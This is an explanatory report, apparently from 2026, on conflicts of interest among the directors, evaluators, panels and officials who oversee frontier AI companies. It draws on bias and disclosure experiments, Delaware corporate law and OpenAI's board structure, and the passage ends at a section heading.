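# Managing conflicts of interest among people who oversee frontier AI

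## What is a conflict of interest, and who oversees frontier AI?

Someone has a conflict of interest when their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgement about a primary one. A doctor who prescribes the drugs of a company that pays her has one, and so does an accountant who audits a client that also buys his consulting. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them. Those who oversee it, including company directors, outside testing organisations, expert panels and government officials, usually have to judge whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. Many of them hold shares in the companies they judge, receive income that traces back to those companies, used to work there or hope to, or depend on the companies for access to what they are judging.

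### The definition

In 1993, Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, defined a conflict of interest in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to sway professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, kept this structure in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, but wrote of circumstances that create a "risk" of undue influence. This report uses the Institute's definition.

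The primary interest is the duty a role exists to serve. A secondary interest is anything else the person or body stands to gain or protect, such as money, a future job, a friendship, a reputation or continued access to a company's models. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and Thompson considered some a desirable part of professional life. Rules focus on money largely because it is easier to measure than friendship or ambition.

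Suppose an engineer at an outside testing organisation must report whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The primary interest is an accurate answer. The engineer also owns a year's salary worth of shares in the model's developer, and their price will probably rise if the model ships on time. Owning such shares is ordinary, but it might influence the engineer's decisions wherever the work calls for discretion, such as how hard to push the model before concluding that it cannot do the task, whether a borderline result counts, and how strongly to word the summary.

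The engineer may report what a colleague without shares would have reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced the report, and the engineer may not be able to either. Because motives are hard to establish, Thompson argues for rules that are based on circumstances anyone can observe and that apply equally to scrupulous and unscrupulous people. Finding that someone has a conflict therefore does not mean that they did anything wrong, and a good record does not remove the conflict.

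Some conflicts are much worse than others. Thompson proposed judging their severity by two factors, which the Institute adopted. The first is how likely the secondary interest is to sway the person's judgement, which depends on the interest's value, how close and long-standing the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The second is how much harm a swayed judgement would do, which depends on what the primary interest protects, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone reviews it.

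Frontier AI looks bad on several of these counts. Discretion is wide because the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute, writing before it took that name in February 2025, judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Review is also difficult. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Unlike a drug trial, which readers can often compare with other trials of the same drug, an assessment of an unreleased model may be the only evidence they have.

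### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Public-sector rules often sort conflicts into three kinds, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined in its 2003 guidelines for public officials. The conflict is actual if the engineer holds the shares while testing that developer's model. It is potential if the engineer holds the shares but currently tests only other companies' models, because a change of assignment would make it actual. It is apparent if the engineer sold the shares last year but an old filing still lists them, because an outsider would reasonably suspect an interest that no longer exists.

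Apparent conflicts matter because conflict-of-interest rules protect public confidence in a judgement as well as the judgement itself. A correct safety assessment is of little use to a government deciding whether to act on it if nobody believes it.

People often use "potential conflict" as a polite name for any tie a person declares. That usage blurs the Institute's definition, under which a conflict is a risk, and exists whether or not bias appears. The engineer who holds shares while testing has a conflict even if the report is flawless.

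Organisations can also have conflicts of interest. These institutional conflicts arise from a body's funding, ownership or contracts, whatever its staff hold personally. Suppose a testing organisation gets half its income from one AI company, or can do its work only with *discretionary access*, meaning access that the company may grant, limit or withdraw as it chooses. The organisation would have a conflict even if every employee truthfully declared that they had no shares or other personal interests in the company. Replacing one tester with another would not remove the conflict, since the new tester's salary would come from the same budget.

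### The tools

The standard ways of handling conflicts differ mainly in how much of the problem they remove.

| Tool | What happens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person tells an employer, a regulator or the public about the interest | The interest, and its pull on the judgement |
| Recusal | The person steps out of a particular decision or assessment | The interest, and any informal influence on colleagues |
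| Divestment | The person sells or gives up the asset | Loyalties, friendships and hopes of a job |
| Blind trust | An independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what it buys or sells | The owner's knowledge of what went in, until the trustee sells it |
| Waiver | An authority lets the person take part despite the conflict | The whole conflict, now with permission |
| Cooling-off period | A fixed time must pass between working for a company and overseeing it, or the reverse | Ties that outlast the period |
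| Separating the checker from the checked | Someone other than the assessed company chooses, pays or directs the assessor | Dependence on whoever now chooses and pays, and often on the company's data |

A waiver is an exception to the other rules, useful when the only people who understand a subject have ties to it. Divestment works well for shares but doesn't work for conflicts that come from a person's career. Separation is the only tool in the table that directly targets institutional conflicts, and it is also the hardest to arrange because somebody has to set up and fund the alternative.

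### Four groups of overseers

**Directors and trustees** have the strongest formal powers. A board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the company's safety policy and withhold a model from release. Shareholders usually elect directors, but two leading developers give some or all of that power to another body. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, elects part of Anthropic's board.

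**Third-party evaluators** are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. They include nonprofits such as METR and commercial firms such as Accenture. They report findings but generally have no power to stop a release. The company usually decides whom to invite. The AI Security Institute wrote that outside evaluations have several benefits, including checking companies' own safety claims, and that they often have legitimacy through their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest". When a company selects the evaluator, that absence has to be shown, because being outside the company does not guarantee it.

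**Advisory panels** assess evidence for governments and international bodies. For example, the European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects the experts, who can alert its AI Office to a model that may pose serious risks. The United Nations General Assembly appoints the members of the UN's own scientific panel on AI. Neither panel can order a company to do anything, but both can influence which findings officials treat as established.

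**Government staff** test models, write rules and, where a law allows it, enforce them. Ministers and presidents appoint those at the top, and agencies hire the rest. This group includes the UK's AI Security Institute, although it does the same kind of testing as a third-party evaluator. In the United States, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. American officials see unreleased models largely by agreement. According to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), a framework that the White House reviewed with four companies in August lets developers submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

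### How oversight stands in late 2026

Most of this oversight is voluntary. The European Union is the main exception, since its AI Act lets the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. In the United States the central document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Later White House statements list SpaceX, xAI's parent, in place of xAI. Amazon's founder and the heads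 of Microsoft came to the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal, in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
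2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, objected that the Accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise of independent assessment by hiring a firm that helped design the controls under review or a firm with no connection to them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter entry requirements, as the article discloses. That is a reason to check the claim, but it holds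 up, because the clause on outside assessment uses "independent" twice without explaining it.

The Accord carries no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the option of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formal industry self-regulation. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg proposed the Accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree to. So the head of a company that would be assessed under the Accord appears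 to have written the terms of the assessment. This is an institutional conflict on its face, even though the terms included outside checking.

The original text had no timetable, but the task force and the six companies agreed on one on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, in the White House wording that Reuters reported and The Jerusalem Post carried in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and each company chooses the auditor that will examine it.

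Two signatories have gone further than hiring an auditor and begun to take in *embedded evaluators*, third parties with continuing, employee-like access inside the company. Anthropic announced a first arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September, before the Accord existed. On 15 October it added a team from METR (six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) and specified that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published its own list of areas and principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first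 phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed about the shortfall but thought the programme plausibly met the Accord, which suggests that the Accord requires little. Anthropic conceded in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

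## Do financial ties change experts' judgements, and does disclosing them help?

Some experts knowingly shade their answers for money, but psychologists who study conflicts of interest mostly think the bias is one the expert doesn't notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often fail to see how far a conflict has compromised them. This matters for policy because penalties can deter deliberate lying but do little about an expert who sincerely believes a convenient answer.

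### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

Suppose the shareholding engineer's first tests suggest that the model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The engineer was hoping for that result, so it looks right to them and they put it in the report. If the tests had gone the other way, the engineer might have checked the scoring for bugs, asked whether the novices were really novices, and run everything again. Each of those checks is good practice, but an engineer who applies them only to unwelcome results will miss errors that produce welcome ones. Psychologists call the general tendency *motivated reasoning*, and this uneven checking is one of the main ways it works.

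Gifts work differently, because a person who accepts a lunch or a free trip tends to feel that they owe something back, even when the gift is small and the giver asks for nothing. The standard example is doctors who accept gifts from drug-company sales representatives. For an AI evaluator, the gift might be early access to a model that few outsiders can study, though this is a guess by analogy.

### Experiments that assign people a side

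Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a financial interest shaped an opinion or the opinion came first. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the interest at random.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors at a Big Four firm judged five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half read that an outside investor had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

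The eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared even though the set-up discouraged bias. The clients were imaginary, and the auditors didn't have to justify their answers to them. The auditors had also signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

The same researchers then ran a more elaborate version with 112 members of the public, in groups made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a bonus for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's figure was $14 million, while the sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million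 and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents recognised that their role had influenced them somewhat, but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, when on average they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat fee, some got a share of their client's success, and some could hope for further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, but there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Agents on a flat fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it, which shows that removing the financial stake is not enough to make someone neutral.

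Moore and colleagues accept that the agents' desire to stay consistent with what they had already said in public could partly explain the result, but they expect working professionals to feel the same pressure more strongly.

Earlier experiments by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that much of the bias forms while people are reading the evidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident, gave both sides the same case file and asked them to predict what a judge who had read it would award. Plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than defendants. In a later version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the file, and 6% of them failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew beforehand. Bias that forms this early would be hard to remove afterwards by asking people to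 be fair. Evaluators may be prone to it too, because they normally know who the client is before they start testing.

### Sponsored research

Medicine has the most data from outside the laboratory on whether money and research findings are associated. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other backers. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

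Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to support a conclusion.

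The reviewers also looked for poor methods that might explain the gap and did not find them. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Checking a study's methods can therefore miss the problem, because some of it lies in how authors word their conclusions.

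None of this proves that money caused the results, because sponsorship isn't assigned at random. A company may mainly fund trials of products it already expects to succeed. It can also choose an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at too low a dose, so that even a well-run trial favours its product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, describes "industrial selection", in which firms fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and otherwise leave them alone. This skews the published record without changing any scientist's mind.

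Skill can produce the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing fungal skin infections, points out that a tool scores higher when its own developers prepare the samples and read the output, because they are its most expert users. In dangerous-capability tests, that expertise could work against the company's interest, since people who know a model well may get more dangerous behaviour out of it than outsiders can.

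Sponsors do not always want flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol drugs, found larger benefits in the independent studies than in the sponsored ones. A plausible reason is that a company about to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates a drug's benefits in animals. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones. AI companies probably have similarly mixed incentives. They have good reason to want accurate tests for their own use, but less reason to want alarming results made public.

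A sponsor can sway an author or pick one who already agrees with it. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on the report, but it matters a lot to someone designing rules, because a ban on owning shares addresses only the first problem.

### What is known about AI and technology research

Research on AI has nothing comparable to the Cochrane review. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and that these papers increasingly cite one another. It did not compare what funded and unfunded authors concluded. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) explains why conflicts of interest matter in language-technology research, but its evidence about skewed findings comes from medicine and nutrition.

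The closest analogue is a study of research on social media, where the companies include Meta, Google and X. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for ties between four platform owners and the researchers behind 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They found ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one by this measure. The measure is broad, since it counts having worked with a company's employee, even if the paper doesn't concern that company. It also misses shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts.

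Financial ties were concentrated among the leading researchers. Only 21% of all authors had one, but almost everyone with six or more papers in these journals did. This makes it harder to assemble a panel of experts with no conflicts.

The study also found that industry ties were common in work on why users share false news and rare in work on how the platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company money led researchers to study users or went to people already interested in them. Either explanation would worry a regulator, because researchers can be accurate on every question they study and still neglect the ones that would embarrass their funders.

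### Why disclosure can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice. This works only if they know how much to discount it and disclosure doesn't change the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both assumptions with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full design. The researchers recruited 147 students and made each one either an estimator, who had to guess what a jar was worth, or an adviser. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that the values lay between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average,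 and estimators always earned more for accuracy.

The experiment varied what advisers earned money for. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about the conflict, while those in the other saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

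| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

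Advisers suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7.10 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice was about $4 higher, so their errors were larger.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in this experiment. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the truth. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested an average of about $236,000 when their conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more this time, but still not enough, and their earnings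 fell from $1.37 a house to $0.87.

Disclosing a conflict can make the advice worse in two ways. An adviser who expects the audience to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Disclosure may also lead to *moral licensing*. Most advisers feel some guilt about misleading people, but exaggeration can start to seem fair once the audience has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

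Disclosure also puts pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but could feel more obliged to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to lose. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a related worry that turning down advice after a disclosure can feel like calling the adviser corrupt. This also held for non-financial interests.

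Disclosing a conflict can also harm advisers who give good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave sound advice but had to declare a conflict. They describe a "disclosure penalty" in the adviser's relationship with the person advised.

### When disclosure helps

Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. Real advisers often can. A doctor, for example, can decline to meet a sales representative. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2013) gave participants that choice. According to Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014), 63% of advisers accepted the conflict when they would not have to disclose it, compared with 33% when they would have to. People wanted to be able to say that they had no conflict. When the same researchers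 made the conflict unavoidable, disclosure made the advice more biased, as in the earlier work.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect of disclosure depends on the norm advisers associate with the setting, because disclosing a conflict brings that norm to mind. Disclosure can reduce bias where the norm is to put clients first, and increase it where the norm is to look after oneself.

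Other experiments have found that disclosure helps when advisers face sanctions. Cain and Banker (2020) doubt the favourable studies, arguing in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is mostly sincere and hard to spot, so there is seldom an obvious lie to punish. This is a good objection to the experiments with sanctions, but it has less force against *Nothing to Declare*, where disclosure worked by getting people to avoid the conflict, so nobody had to detect bias.

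In another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy found that reputation curbed biased advice only when there was no disclosure (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, 2021). Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Laws that make drug companies report their payments to doctors have had mixed results. In a randomised field experiment, Rose, Sah and colleagues told patients about their doctors' industry ties (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). They concluded that disclosure is no panacea if the aim is for patients to allow for possible bias in their decisions.

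The biggest difference between the good and bad results of disclosure is whether the adviser can get rid of the conflict. When advisers can, having to declare it gives them a reason to do so. When they can't, a lot depends on who receives the advice. Patients and house buyers usually don't know how far to discount it. Experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, may know, and Cain expects disclosure to help them.

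### Applying this to safety evaluators

None of these experiments used people who test AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI benchmarks, with language models playing the companies, funders and regulators. However, the paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its main case study is about keeping test questions secret. Any claim about how conflicts affect safety evaluators is therefore an extrapolation from auditors, students and drug trials.

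Some of this evidence applies fairly well to people who oversee frontier AI. The auditors were biased on cases where the rules gave no clear answer, and evaluators of frontier models face such cases all the time. The experiments with agents also suggest that a rule against holding shares, like the one Anthropic set for its embedded evaluators, doesn't remove an important influence, because working for a client can be enough to bias a judgement. An evaluator's client is usually the company being assessed.

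The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI evaluators. Unlike students guessing at coins for an hour, evaluators work in teams over weeks, often to a written protocol, and their careers depend on other specialists respecting their work. These differences might reduce the bias or only hide it better, and nobody has measured which. The direction of the bias could also vary. An evaluator whose donors or colleagues expect AI to be dangerous has a side, just as one whose client wants to release a model does, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of both "ideological capture" and capture by industry.

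The experiments suggest that disclosure rules should distinguish between ties an evaluator can drop and ties it can't. Shares, consulting fees and gifts are easy to give up, and many people probably would give them up if they had to disclose them. An organisation that needs a company's permission to see its models cannot drop that tie and still do the work. Disclosing the tie warns readers, but they have to guess how much to discount the organisation's findings. In the coin experiment, somebody eventually announced what was in the jar, but people relying on a report that a model passed its safety tests may not find out how wrong the report was until the model is in use, if at all.

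## What conflicts do directors and trustees of AI companies face?

Directors can stop a release, and they also owe the company a *duty of loyalty* that courts enforce. They must put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own and must not use their position for private gain. The main operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's version of the duty applies to their boards.

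The duty of loyalty was designed to address self-dealing, and it does that fairly well. It is much less effective when a director gains from a risky release in the same way as every other shareholder.

### What Delaware law counts as a conflict

Imagine a director who owns a data-centre business from which the AI company wants to rent computers. As a director she should want a low rent, and as an owner she wants a high one. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, which the state rewrote in March 2025, offers three ways to protect such a deal from legal challenge, as the law firm BCLP sets out:

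- The director discloses the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it instead.
- Stockholders with no interest in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

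The 2025 amendments also made it easier for a company's deals with its controlling stockholder to receive lenient review in court. Previously, such a deal generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders. Now either is enough, unless the controlling stockholder is taking the company private (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms*, 2025). Courts must also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has decided that the director meets the stock exchange's independence standards. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. The amendments do not displace the core fiduciary duties that judges have developed, as the law firm Skadden (2025) notes.

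These procedures deal with directors who have a separate interest in a transaction. The decision to release a model seldom involves such an interest. A director with $50 million of company shares gains if a release raises the share price, but so do all the other shareholders, and corporate law generally treats this as a sign that the director's interests match theirs.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when striking that balance. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of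 the public harmed by a model cannot sue the board for breaching this duty.

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a director with $50 million of shares in the company has a conflict of interest if her primary interest is judging safety accurately. Delaware law starts from a different primary interest, so it can permit a shareholding that a safety rule would forbid.

### What "independent" means to a stock exchange

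Exchange rules also overlook conflicts that come from owning shares. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, mainly tests whether a director is independent of management. A director fails if the company employed them in the past three years, if it paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period (not counting board fees), or if a close relative is one of its executives. Owning shares does not disqualify a director, because Nasdaq wants directors who will stand up to the chief executive on shareholders' behalf, and a large shareholder has good reason to do that.

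A director can therefore pass the exchange's independence test while standing to gain or lose a fortune on the company's next release. The test would also miss less obvious ties, such as a director's marriage to a researcher at one of the company's outside evaluators. The exchange's definition is the obvious one for companies to borrow for the independent board committees in the White House Accord, but it would let them staff those committees entirely with large shareholders.

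### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has tried to separate safety decisions from shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that sells the products and raises money from investors. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation. Both have legal powers over charities, and both attached conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones for conflicts of interest are:

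- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
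- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He may attend its board meetings and must receive the information that its directors regularly get.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies.
- People who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

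The restriction to the mission is the most unusual of these, because it requires directors to ignore an interest that corporate law normally requires them to serve. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the reorganisation, called it the most important concession but maintained that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The rule will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can usually find a reason that mentions the mission, such as that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The director may well believe this argument, and it may even be true.

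The two boards also overlap. When the reorganisation took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to supervise, as Foundation directors, decisions they had made as company directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board, which still allows a large overlap.

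Some of the other conditions are weaker than they sound. The company's own board decides which of its members count as independent, and the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver the training. The chair's right to information depends on what the company's directors receive, so management could withhold information from the chair by also withholding it from the directors. But California has advantages that few outside overseers of AI companies share. It can take disputes to court, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable costs of any experts the state hires to review certain major changes, such as a change of control.

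### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

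Christiano joined the Foundation's board seven weeks before Delaware's one-year deadline, and he would count towards Delaware's requirement as long as he stays off the company's board. He may not satisfy California's version, which requires a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

Christiano is a former employee judging a former employer, which is a conflict in itself. He also has a public position to defend. In November he said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. People who think the danger is exaggerated could reasonably ask whether he can judge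 a borderline model with an open mind, just as others would ask about a director with a lot of shares. But expertise almost always comes with opinions, and Christiano has made his reasoning public, so people can dispute it in a way they can't dispute a shareholding.

### Outside investments at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. But he has invested in many other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. In May 2024, when OpenAI announced a deal to use Reddit's content, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This is roughly the first route in Delaware's section 144, in which the conflict is disclosed and people with no stake then decide.

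Recusal suits a conflict over a single contract. It would work much less well for a chief executive whose outside investments depended on the general growth of AI, because almost every major decision would affect those investments and he could not recuse himself from every one.

OpenAI once had a stricter rule for its board. When it created its first for-profit arm in 2019, it said that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in that arm at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2024 it announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The conditions the attorneys general set in 2025 require such policies but don't specify their contents, cap the number of directors with shares, or bar shareholding directors from safety votes.

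### The Foundation's own shares

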